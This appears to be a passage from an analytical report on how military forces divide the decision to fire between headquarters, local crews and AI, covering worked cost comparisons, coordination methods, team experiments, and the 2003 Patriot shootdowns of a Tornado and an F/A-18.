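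Galey would keep a short, explicit list of decisions at the top: those with a high risk of escalation, those that use extremely scarce assets, and those with irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to keep any other decision central would have to justify it. He warns that if planners describe every target as politically critical, every decision will go back to the top.

He also thinks complicated plans encourage central control. When a strike depends on exact timing across several services, a small change by one unit can endanger the other units, so the commander has good reason to want to approve it. Planners can therefore make delegation safer by simplifying the plan before anyone discusses who decides what.

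The list is hard to apply to the missile scenario. Shooting at the contact could start a wider conflict if it is a foreign patrol aircraft. The shot would also use up one of a limited number of interceptors, and nobody could undo it. An anxious staff officer could therefore put it under any of the three headings, even though there may be no time to ask for approval. The list needs thresholds, such as how few interceptors count as "extremely scarce". It works better for slower decisions, such as whether to bomb the airfield the missile came from.

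Galey's advice is also in tension with the Norwegian proposal. Galey relies on shared information to keep independent decisions consistent, while Stensrud and colleagues describe missions in which the pilot does better by not sharing it. The two are partly compatible, because a pilot who does not transmit can study the commander's intent before take-off and may still be able to receive information. But headquarters cannot see what the pilot sees, so it cannot check that its picture of the situation still matches the pilot's. Perrow's warning also applies to information, since a mistaken "hostile" label would spread through a tightly connected force as fast as a correct one.

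### When central control is the better choice

In some cases a commander could easily meet Galey's burden of proof. *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, explains why the US Air Force and Navy still need to make some decisions centrally even though both have adopted mission command.

Scarcity is one reason commanders keep a decision central. A ground commander with four aircraft will find something useful for them to do, but cannot know whether a neighbouring commander needs them more. At the Battle of Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943, each American air unit answered to the ground commander it supported. Critics at the time said this contributed to the defeat because it made poor use of the air force as a whole, and by July the US Army Air Forces had put central control into their doctrine.

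Long-range missiles raise the same problem at sea. Robert Rubel, whose work Kikuchi discusses, argues that a ship attacking with only its own sensors cannot use its missiles' full range and may waste them on minor targets. The enemy's defences may also stop a single ship's missiles, so several ships need to fire together. The naval writer Dmitry Filipoff would therefore give the authority to fire anti-ship missiles to higher commanders, who have a better view of the battle. He thinks few ideas could damage massed fire as much as mission command. His argument is strong when applied to planned attacks, where a ship can wait for others to join, but a ship defending itself against a missile already in flight usually cannot wait.

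Commanders on the scene do not always have better information, either. Rubel notes that when opposing fleets are beyond each other's horizon, a distant headquarters with access to many sensors may know more about a ship's surroundings than its captain does, though the opposite may also be true. Scott Swift, a Pacific Fleet commander who generally favoured decentralised control, thought a senior officer with the whole picture might spot a weakness that nobody on the scene could see. Commanders therefore have reason to check, before each operation and perhaps again during it, whether Simon's second reason for delegating applies.

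The strongest political reason to centralise a decision is to reduce uncertainty at headquarters. Kikuchi reports the historian Martin van Creveld's observation that centralising makes the senior commander more certain and subordinates less so, while delegating requires headquarters to accept more uncertainty. This is tolerable for most tactical choices. An admiral does not need to know at every moment which way a destroyer is turning. But a government trying to keep a nuclear-armed neighbour out of a war may need to know exactly who is about to fire and at what, even if this leaves crews waiting without knowing why. This reason becomes much weaker once the political consequences are settled, for instance after full-scale war has begun.

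Like Filipoff, Galey would centralize decisions about escalation and the allocation of critical resources. They disagree most clearly about massed missile attacks. A ship's magazine is limited but hardly "extremely scarce", so Galey's list would leave the decision to fire with captains, while Filipoff would take that decision away from them.

### Dividing work between people and AI

Delegating to a machine raises the same questions. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) proposes allocating each function mainly according to how much it needs speed and how bad a failure would be. Against an incoming volley of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, doing nothing may be so harmful that full AI control is worth the risk of error. The paper would leave approval of a hypersonic attack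 to a person, because that decision depends much more on context than on speed.

They reject a fixed division of labour because the same function may be urgent one day and not the next. They want an adaptive rule that moves a function between people and AI as circumstances change. The rule would reflect the commander's intent and the nation's objectives, and staff could develop the scenarios for it in war games. This is sensible, but somebody must still decide who makes the switch. If software moves a decision from a person to a machine because it calculates that time is short, the software controls who has the right to decide, and a fault in its clock or threat estimate would change the chain of command.

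Simpson and colleagues also warn against relying on a high confidence score. Suppose an AI system is 99% confident that an attack has begun. If acting on a false alarm would have irreversible strategic consequences, 99% may not be enough. The score may also be misleading, because a model can produce a high score in situations unlike any in its training data, and an opponent has good reason to create such situations. Keeping a person in charge reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a commander who sees "99%" on a screen may take a larger risk than they otherwise would.

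They consider AI safer for making sense of data than for making decisions, because people add context to the output and several specialised programs are unlikely to all miss the same thing. They also expect a failure in a tactical decision to do less harm than one in a strategic decision, though they concede that a tactical mistake can have strategic effects.

The response to an incoming volley is easy to delegate to a machine, because it must be fast and failing to act would be terrible. An unidentified contact near the ship is a harder case, because either waiting or shooting could be disastrous. Urgency is a reason to delegate that decision too, but when a mistake could be so serious, there is also reason to leave it to a person. A commander therefore has to compare the possible harm from waiting with the possible harm from shooting.

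Commanders may also find it hard to judge a decision's consequences from its type. Richard and colleagues imagine an AI system that proposes to reassign two army units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other protects the main attacking force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it goes into action. A tester who grouped both as "unit reassignments" and examined only the harmless one might approve the whole category. A commander who delegated "reassignments" to the system would make the same mistake. The limit on delegation would have to specify what the unit is doing at the time, for example by excluding any unit that protects another within a few hours of an attack.

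### A worked comparison

According to the Swedish researcher Berndt Brehmer, whom Stensrud and colleagues cite, delegating risks a wrong decision and not delegating risks taking too long. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these risks can be compared.

A missile flies toward a ship at 280 metres a second. The early-warning crew sees it 28 kilometres away, 100 seconds before impact. The interceptor takes 40 seconds to launch and reach the missile, which leaves 60 seconds to decide. Headquarters needs 45 seconds, including the time to exchange messages, and the local crew needs 10, so both can decide in time if the link works.

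Headquarters is slower than the crew but more accurate, perhaps because it has civilian flight plans and more sensors. It orders a wrong engagement for 0.5% of contacts, compared with 2% for the crew. The penalty for a wrong engagement, such as shooting down an airliner, is 1,000 points. When nobody decides in time, the average penalty is only 100 points, because some contacts are harmless and some missiles miss.

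The average loss from a timely decision is therefore 0.005 × 1,000, or 5 points, if headquarters makes it and 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 points, if the crew does. If *p* is the chance that the link fails, the three possible arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Average cost per contact | *p* = 0% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 5(1 − *p*) + 100*p* | 5 | 14.5 | 33.5 | 52.5 |
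| Full delegation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Delegation only on link failure | 5(1 − *p*) + 20*p* | 5 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

With a link that fails 30% of the time, central control loses 33.5 points on average and full delegation loses 20. Delegating only when the link fails loses 9.5, because the crew decides only when headquarters cannot. If central control and full delegation were the only options, full delegation would be better when 5(1 − *p*) + 100*p* exceeds 20, where *p* is the probability that the link fails. This is true when *p* is above about 16%.

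The result depends heavily on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong engagement loses 2,000 points, full delegation beats central control only when the link fails more than a third of the time. If the penalty is 5,000, a decision by the crew loses 0.02 × 5,000, or 100 points on average, the same as no decision. Delegation then gains nothing at any failure rate, and full delegation does harm whenever the link works, because headquarters could have decided with an average loss of 25. This supports Galey's exception for irreversible consequences, but it also shows that the exception depends on how often the crew is wrong. If training or better sensors cut the crew's error rate from 2% to 1%, delegation would again be worthwhile when the link fails.

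Headquarters can decide too late even when the link is working. If the crew first sees the missile at less than about 24 kilometres, fewer than 45 seconds remain for the decision, which is never enough time for headquarters. Delays also build up when several contacts appear at once. Suppose two appear together and headquarters handles them one at a time. It would finish the second after 90 seconds, 30 seconds too late, and the loss from the pair would be 105 points under central control, compared with 40 under full delegation. A rule that delegates only when the link fails would not help here. The commander would need to add another trigger, such as more than one contact waiting for a decision.

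The calculation counts wrong engagements but omits the chance that a crew or a headquarters decides in time and wrongly holds fire at a real missile. It covers only one crew, so it also omits the risk that two crews fire at the same target or that one uses an interceptor another ship will need. It measures shooting down an airliner and damage to a warship on the same scale. A government might reject that comparison, and might refuse to accept even a tiny chance of starting a war, regardless of the average result.

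It also assumes that the link fails at random. An opponent who knows that crews must wait for permission has more reason to jam the link, so the failure rate partly depends on the arrangement the commander chooses. Jamming may also deprive the crew of some of its own data and make its errors more common. If the penalty for a wrong engagement is 1,000 points, delegating on link failure remains better than central control until the crew's error rate rises from 2% to 10%.

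The calculation also assumes that the crew knows at once when the link has failed. If the crew waits the full 45 seconds for an answer, it has 15 seconds left and needs 10, so the commander must tell the crew exactly how long to wait.

Real commanders would also struggle to measure the error rates. To tell a rate of 2% from one of 0.5% with reasonable confidence, a navy would need to test the crew and the headquarters on several hundred realistic contacts each. Crews under attack may also make mistakes that they never make in an exercise.

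## How do units that decide for themselves stay coordinated, and how well does it work?

When units can fire without asking permission, several may fire at the same target. Suppose four missiles approach four ships, each ship has time for one shot, and each captain picks a missile at random. A captain passes over any given missile with probability 3/4, so all four pass over it with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. On average, nobody shoots at 1.27 of the four missiles, and 1.27 interceptors go to missiles that another ship has already engaged. The captains pick four different missiles less than 10% of the time.

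A larger fleet has the same problem. If ten ships each choose one of ten missiles at random, the chance that no ship shoots at a given missile is 35%, and it approaches 37% as both numbers grow together. Better interceptors would not stop the missiles that no ship shoots at. Real captains do not choose at random, but they may do worse. If four ships facing four missiles all shoot at the nearest one, the other three get through.

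A rule agreed beforehand can remove the gap without any messages. The admiral gives each ship a quarter of the sky, and if one missile comes from each quarter, every captain knows which one to shoot. Forces have several other ways to coordinate, which differ in how much they rely on the network.

| Means of coordination | Needed before the fight | Needed from the network during it | A typical failure |
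|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors and priorities | Agreed boundaries and rules | Nothing | The attackers all come through one sector |
| Commander's intent | A clear purpose and shared training | Nothing | Several units pursue the same purpose in the same way |
| Shared picture | Common rules for reporting tracks | Frequent updates to every unit | Every unit acts on the same false track |
| One unit directing another's fire | Compatible weapons and authority for the shot | Precise, almost continuous target data | The link breaks while the interceptor is in flight |
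| Bidding for tasks | An agreed way to value tasks | Short messages in both directions | A bid goes missing or overstates a unit's chances |

### Rules that need no messages

Fixed sectors work only if the attackers spread out. If each of the four missiles comes from a random direction, each sector has a 32% chance of being empty. On average, 1.27 missiles again go unengaged, because some sectors contain more missiles than their ship can handle. An opponent who has worked out the boundaries could send all four through one sector. Planners can add a priority rule, such as having a ship with an empty sector help the neighbour on its left, but the captain then has to know what is happening in the neighbour's sector.

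Rules are more dependable for keeping friendly units apart. Stensrud and colleagues note that the planned route of a silent-running aircraft also helps keep it clear of other military flights and airliners. In June 1944, Allied ground crews painted black and white stripes on the aircraft that would support the Normandy landings so that gunners could recognize them by sight. Planners expected the number of aircraft to overwhelm electronic identification.

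Subordinates learn from the commander's intent what matters, but not who should do what. If four captains all know that tomorrow's landing depends on one transport ship, they may all shoot at the missile closest to it, so they also need a rule for dividing the work.

The best way to divide work among units depends partly on how predictable the fight is. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) describe an earlier command and control experiment that compared teams organised by function with "divisional" teams, whose units each have a mixture of capabilities. Functional teams did better when tasks were predictable, and divisional teams coped better with uncertainty. The US Navy's warfare commanders divide their work by function, while a ship that handles everything in its own sector is closer to the divisional model.

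Units also need to communicate more when something unexpected happens. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, a study of a military cell that deals with fleeting targets, explains that planners can usually arrange for one team to finish before the next begins, but when surprises occur, the teams depend on each other and have to adjust as they go. A force that relies on prior rules may therefore need its network most when the plan breaks down, which is also a good time for an opponent to jam it.

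### Sharing a picture

If all the ships see the same tracks, they can divide the missiles by position instead of assigning each ship a fixed direction. Each captain counts the missiles from north to south, and ship 1 takes the first, ship 2 the second, and so on. Nobody has to announce a choice, because each captain can work out what the others will do. Advocates of networked forces call this kind of coordination *self-synchronisation*.

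The rule fails if the picture is wrong. If four missiles, A, B, C and D, are incoming and the network shows B as two separate tracks, every captain counts five: A, B, B again, C and D. Ships 2 and 3 both shoot at B, ship 4 shoots at C, and nobody shoots at D. Comparing displays would not reveal the mistake, because they all agree. If only ship 4 has the duplicate, the displays differ, and ship 4 counts C as the fourth missile. It shoots at C along with ship 3, and D gets through again.

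Duplicates can appear when two radars report the same object in slightly different places. One radar may be misaligned, its ship may have the wrong position for itself, or its report may arrive late. In a ten-second delay, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels 2.5 kilometres. Software must determine whether two nearby reports describe one aircraft or two. A strict matching rule leaves duplicates, while a loose one may merge two attackers flying side by side and hide one of them.

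Link 16, a data link that American and other NATO forces use to exchange tracks, reduces duplication by making one unit responsible for reporting each track, normally the unit with the best data. But manufacturers have interpreted the message standard differently, and tests have found aircraft that carry Link 16 but cannot exchange everything they should.

Repeated reports can also look like independent evidence. Suppose a frigate labels a contact "probable hostile" and an early-warning aircraft passes the label on. If the label comes back to the frigate without a record of its source, the crew may think a second observer agrees with them.

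On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, its air defence mistook friendly aircraft for a German raid. According to the usual explanation, a fault in a coastal radar made aircraft inland appear to be approaching from the sea. Each controller had good reason, given the plots, to send up fighters to intercept them, but the radar detected those fighters as well, so the apparent raid grew and controllers sent more. Spitfires then shot down two Hurricanes, killing one of the pilots.

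### Firing at another unit's target

In *cooperative engagement*, one unit supplies the target data and another fires, as when USS Princeton hit a target over the horizon. The firing ship needs much better data to shoot than to know where to look. *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), by the American research institute RAND, treats a position less than one second old as good enough to cue a fighter's fire-control system, and one between one and ten seconds old as good only for general direction.

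The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability shares radar measurements among ships instead of finished tracks. A processor on each ship combines the measurements in the same way, so several radars that each detect a missile only intermittently can together produce one continuous track. Combining the measurements also reduces duplicate tracks. But the ships need a faster and more reliable link than they would for sharing ordinary tracks.

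The firing ship may guide the interceptor using data from the remote sensor, or another unit may take over guidance after launch. Either way, the captain may be shooting at a target that the ship's own sensors cannot check. If the early-warning crew can also order the launch, the captain no longer controls how many interceptors the ship keeps for its own defence. Before connecting the weapon to the remote sensor, the force therefore has to settle who may use the ship's interceptors and who may abort the shot.

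### Bidding for tasks

A force can let units bid for tasks during the fight instead of assigning tasks in advance. Niewood, Grant and Lewis (2019), in *A New Battle Command Architecture for Multi-Domain Operations*, propose a version called "task brokering". Units from any service would advertise the effects they could currently produce, and a broker would match each task to the most suitable unit. The broker would consider the time needed, the unit's chances of success and survival, and what else the unit could be doing.

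Niewood and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, doubt that a force under attack would have enough bandwidth to send all its data to everyone. They also point out that most of the data would be irrelevant to most users. Under their proposal, units would instead exchange short, standard estimates of how well they could perform a task. A secret weapon could then take part without revealing how it works, and another system could produce a rough estimate for an army unit that was too busy fighting to answer.

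Suppose three units face three missiles, and each unit can shoot at only one. Their estimated chances of success are as follows.

| Unit | Missile A | Missile B | Missile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Ship | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The simplest method is to accept the highest estimate, then the highest of those that remain. The fighter gets A, the ship gets C, and the uncrewed aircraft is left with B, which it will probably miss. On average, the three units stop 1.7 missiles (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2).

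They do better if each unit bids for its best target with the amount it would lose by taking its second choice:

1. The fighter bids 10 points for A, because its chance would fall from 90% to 80% if it took B instead.
2. The uncrewed aircraft bids 30 points for A, because its chance would fall from 70% to 40% if it took C.
3. The ship bids 10 points for C, because its chance would fall from 60% to 50% if it took B.
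4. The uncrewed aircraft wins A and the ship wins C. The fighter has lost A, so it takes B.

The units now stop an average of 2.1 missiles (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6). The fighter gives up its best target because it has a good alternative and the uncrewed aircraft does not. With more units, the bidding could take several rounds.

A single lost message or bad estimate can spoil this result. If the fighter never receives the uncrewed aircraft's bid, it acts as if it has won A, so both aircraft attack A and neither attacks B. If the uncrewed aircraft estimates its chance against A at 70% but the real chance is 30%, it still wins A, and the average falls back to 1.7.

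The bids also give all three missiles equal weight. If missile B were heading for an aircraft carrier, the commander would want to give it more weight and would have to do so before the bidding began. Whoever writes the scoring formula therefore sets the priorities for every later round. The bidding determines only which unit responds, so the winner still needs engagement authority.

Niewood and colleagues recognise that task brokering requires a change in authority. They propose organising headquarters by function and letting each one assign tasks to any relevant unit in any service, but they say the services are reluctant to give up control of their own forces. They also report "convincing evidence" from MITRE's experiments that AI would make brokering much more effective, but give no figures.

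A broker can also become overloaded. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) models a headquarters that makes more mistakes the faster it has to decide. Each mistake confuses the units below and produces new requests for decisions. If each mistake leads to two new requests and half of all commands are mistaken, each command creates one new request on average, so the headquarters never catches up.

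In a simulation by Hubbard and colleagues, a conventional hierarchy's performance stayed almost steady as the workload rose, then collapsed. Overload at one point spread to the superior and from there to other subordinates. A broker that directed tasks away from struggling units let the organisation handle a heavier load, but it too eventually collapsed. The researchers suggest other remedies, including giving lower levels more power, reducing the need for coordination and using command by negation. They intended the model to show general tendencies, not to predict when a real headquarters would fail. Still, it gives commanders a reason to delegate more before performance declines, since there may be little warning.

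### The Link 16 trials

The best-known evidence that shared information improves combat performance comes from a US Air Force project in the mid-1990s. At the request of Congress, the Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16. The pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties during regular training. The fights took place by day and at night, and ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen. The opponents had only voice radio.

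| Conditions | Opponents "killed" per F-15 lost, voice only | With Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

By day, the F-15s with voice alone lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 opponents they shot down, while those with Link 16 lost about 12.

RAND later tried to explain the difference. An AWACS early-warning aircraft directed the F-15s in both groups. Its controllers could report about three tracks every ten seconds by voice, so reading out the positions of all nine aircraft in a four-against-four fight, including the AWACS, would take 30 seconds. RAND's analysts considered a report useless after ten seconds. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry an accurate track, and it shows the tracks on a screen, so pilots no longer had to build the picture in their heads from what they heard.

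Pilots told RAND that the time this saved let them attack more often before running out of fuel, approach from a better position, and drive an opponent toward other F-15s waiting with their radars off. The leader of a pair could also use the wingman to attack, whereas with voice alone the wingman usually flew defensively in case an unseen opponent appeared.

The trial is good evidence for the value of shared information, because both groups had the same kind of aircraft and the same kind of AWACS control. It is much weaker evidence for delegation, because formal authority did not change, although wingmen with Link 16 probably made more of their own attack decisions. No group had Link 16 but kept wingmen in their old role, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from shared information and how much came from letting wingmen attack.

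Supporters of "network-centric warfare" argued that better networks lead to shared awareness, that shared awareness leads to self-synchronisation, and that this makes a force more effective. The Air Force measured the first and last steps in this sequence, but not how the pilots understood the situation or made decisions, so the steps between are uncertain. To study them, RAND formally interviewed two pilots, held discussions with four others, and modelled one illustrative fight. Its analysts called the evidence consistent with the theory but not fully conclusive. The Pentagon offices that paid for the study had also developed the framework it applied, and a co-author of the theory monitored the project.

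### Hierarchies and "edge" teams

Another group of experiments compared conventional hierarchies with *edge organisations*. Alberts and Hayes use this term for organisations that move both information and power to the people closest to the problem. The experiments used ELICIT, an online game in which 17 players try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen. The players receive 68 clues between them over the first ten minutes, but no player receives enough to solve the plot alone.

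*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) reports on 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In the hierarchy, one leader supervised four teams, each responsible for one of four questions. The edge teams had no leader and divided the work themselves. The researchers analysed 210 individual answers.

Speed scores ran from 0 for the slowest answer to 1 for the fastest possible. Edge players averaged 0.47 and hierarchy players 0.33, a difference of about nine minutes. Accuracy was 0.69 in the edge teams and 0.66 in the hierarchies, which was not a statistically significant difference.

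The edge players' speed advantage appeared only in the half of the groups where players could send each other "postcards" with their current theory of the plot. Hierarchy players averaged 0.25 for speed with postcards and 0.47 without them, which was about the same as the edge players' average. Postcards raised average accuracy overall from 0.61 to 0.72, but they slowed down the hierarchy, where players could send them only to their immediate superior or subordinates.

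The researchers also reorganised two of the groups halfway through. When one group changed from an edge team to a hierarchy, its answers came more than 20 minutes later on average, though it recovered in the next session. The other group changed from a hierarchy to an edge team and became about 15 minutes faster. This suggests that taking back delegated decisions may itself slow a group temporarily, but only one group changed in each direction.

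Leweling and Nissen's ELICIT experiment provides little evidence about decision rights, because they changed players' access to information at the same time as the structure. Edge players could use all four of the game's shared screens, while most hierarchy players could use only their own team's. Players in both structures also submitted their own answers, which were not binding on anyone else. Leweling and Nissen left how to represent decision rights in the game to future research.

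The game also leaves out much of the coordination problem, because players waste nothing by giving the same answer, while two ships that shoot at the same missile use up an extra interceptor. NATO researchers later designed ELICIT experiments closer to this problem. *Introduction to ELICIT* (Alberts, 2019) describes them as involving several organisations that depend on each other's operations but have no single chain of command.

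Other experiments in this tradition do not consistently favour the flattest organisation. Manso ran ELICIT with software agents instead of people and found that more networked arrangements produced more shared information and awareness. But the arrangement that achieved the most for its effort was "Coordinated C2", a middle level on NATO's scale, in which units link their plans but remain separate organisations. CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, found signs that teams had better shared awareness and located targets more accurately when leaders gave direct orders than when leaders relied on a plan or on influence. Technical problems left CNA's researchers unsure how far to trust this result.

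### Moving the planning instead of the information

An experiment to separate the effect of information from that of authority would need four groups, one for each combination of poor or good information and central or local decisions. The Link 16 trial compared poor and good information under the same formal control, while ELICIT changed both information and authority at once. Research on *multiteam systems*, in which several specialised teams work toward a common goal, comes closer to testing the effect of changing who decides.

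In *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2013) studied 210 multiteam systems, each made up of three six-person teams with different specialities. Decentralised planning improved performance by making the teams more proactive and ambitious, but it also led them to take excessive risks and coordinate badly, which outweighed the benefits. Earlier research on small, independent teams had mostly found decentralisation helpful. A bold plan may be good for the team that makes it but leave a neighbouring team without support it was counting on.

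This result suggests that local plans will not necessarily fit together. The study was about planning, so it does not show that a captain should ask permission for each shot. A force could plan centrally, assign sectors and still let each captain decide when to fire.

Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems*, observed 76 multiteam systems over three rounds and found that hierarchy can harm coordination too. A central leadership team reduced members' mental fatigue, which helped them learn, but it also weakened coordination between the teams, which made learning harder. The reduction in fatigue faded over the rounds.

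Lanaj and colleagues varied who made the plans and measured how well the system performed, while Matusik and colleagues varied the command structure and measured how well members learned. These differences may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether central control helps coordination. Perhaps a central plan keeps teams from getting in each other's way, while a central leadership team gives them less reason to talk to each other.

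Central staff can also help teams coordinate without making their decisions for them. In *Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems* (2016), de Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied 236 systems of 14 members each, on a US Air Force leadership course that affected the participants' careers. Members with experience of several functions were better placed to coordinate with other teams, but the system depended on a central "integration team" to keep them informed about the whole operation. Without that team, they risked neglecting difficult, specialised tasks. For the earlier *Leadership in Multiteam Systems*, DeChurch and Marks had 384 undergraduates fight a simulated F-22 battle in 64 three-team systems. Training the leaders in either strategy or coordination improved coordination between the teams.

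These experiments are large by the standards of team research, but they were simulations, where nobody was tired from weeks at sea or afraid of being killed. They support the idea that a force needs someone to maintain the connections between units, even if that person does not approve each action. However, they cannot establish how much authority an admiral should give a particular captain.

### The Battle of Britain and Normandy

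Galey argues for sharing information widely while leaving most decisions to subordinates, and uses the Battle of Britain as an example. In 1940, the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command combined reports from coastal radars and from the Observer Corps, whose members watched and listened for aircraft inland. It passed the combined picture by telephone to headquarters across the country. Sector stations, each responsible for part of the sky, used it to guide fighters toward the German formations.

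Galey says that the sector stations also kept the decision to send up the fighters. This gives them more authority than they normally had. Fighter Command divided the decisions among four levels:

| Level | Main decisions in 1940 |
|---|---|
| Fighter Command headquarters | Which radar tracks were real, whether they were hostile, and how many squadrons each region had |
| Group headquarters, each covering a large region | Which squadrons to send against which raid, and when |
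| Sector station | How to steer the fighters to the raid |
| Formation leader in the air | How to attack once the enemy was in sight |

Fighter Command therefore identified radar tracks and allocated scarce squadrons centrally, while choices that depended on seconds and on what a pilot could see were made locally. A central "filter room" compared overlapping radar reports and removed duplicates before anyone else acted on them. Fighter Command could delegate interception partly because it had kept control of the radar picture.

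Sharing a common picture did not make Fighter Command's groups cooperate. Keith Park, whose group defended south-east England, wanted squadrons from the neighbouring group to protect his airfields while his own were fighting. He complained that they arrived late or went elsewhere. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, that group's commander, preferred to attack with several squadrons together, which took longer to assemble. The two men had access to much the same information but disagreed about how to use it. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, had the authority to settle the dispute but largely left it to them.

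Galey's other main example is Operation Overlord, the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944, which he uses to answer the objection that the Battle of Britain was a defensive campaign and so is weak evidence about complicated attacks. Allied headquarters planned the air campaign centrally and set its priorities. Once it began, the tactical air commanders redirected fighter-bombers as German forces moved and the ground battle changed, without waiting for a higher headquarters to decide on each engagement. Galey finds similar arrangements in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War, where airborne controllers sent strike aircraft to new targets as the battle developed.

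These cases show that large air forces can combine central planning with local decisions, but not that they won because of it. By June 1944 the Allies had far more aircraft over Normandy than the Germans did, so they could make more mistakes without losing than Fighter Command could in 1940. Galey chose successful campaigns and did not compare them with similar ones in which commanders made more of the decisions centrally. He also does not discuss Kasserine, where decentralised control of aircraft worked badly.

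## What happened when crews and machines shared the decision to fire in air defence?

Air-defence crews have shared the decision to fire with machines for about forty years. Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the US Army introduced in January 1984, has semi-automatic and automatic modes much like those of Aegis. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

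Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, learned this from a contractor's engineer. Patriot works lower down, where friendly jets and airliners also fly and mistakes are much more likely, so the Army told its first crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for people to handle step by step, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army went on to cut crew training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls.

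### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. Its equipment sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. There was no reply, so the crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

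The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement. Patriot's computer used broad criteria meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq had. Whoever approved the broad criteria had therefore made part of the decision about how to identify the aircraft.

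The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked its encrypted signal, Mode 4, before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, which the missile battery had not loaded. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

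The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

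DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, but attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful for deciding what to delegate, because transponders will sometimes fail, but a force can choose how much to rely on them.

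### The order that fired a missile

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each Patriot shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

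American doctrine treats committing a weapon and engaging with it as separate steps, and this officer intended only to commit. The standby setting was supposed to keep the two steps apart, but in automatic mode an order to prepare became an order to fire.

Official findings on the crews are harder to reconcile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries mistook the jet for a missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but the public summary did not explain how. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He also reports that an army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation he attributes to hindsight. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that US Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary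 action. Hawley's account explains the launch better than the public summary does, but it is one expert's reconstruction, and the public record does not show how long anyone had to stop the shot.

### What changed in Patriot

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations in the war, responded by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this made Patriot unusable in combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

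The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and that Tornado cockpits warn of every kind of transponder failure. In the United States, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, called for repairs to Mode 4. Mode 4 had already performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also wanted better links between air-defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over Patriot's main actions.

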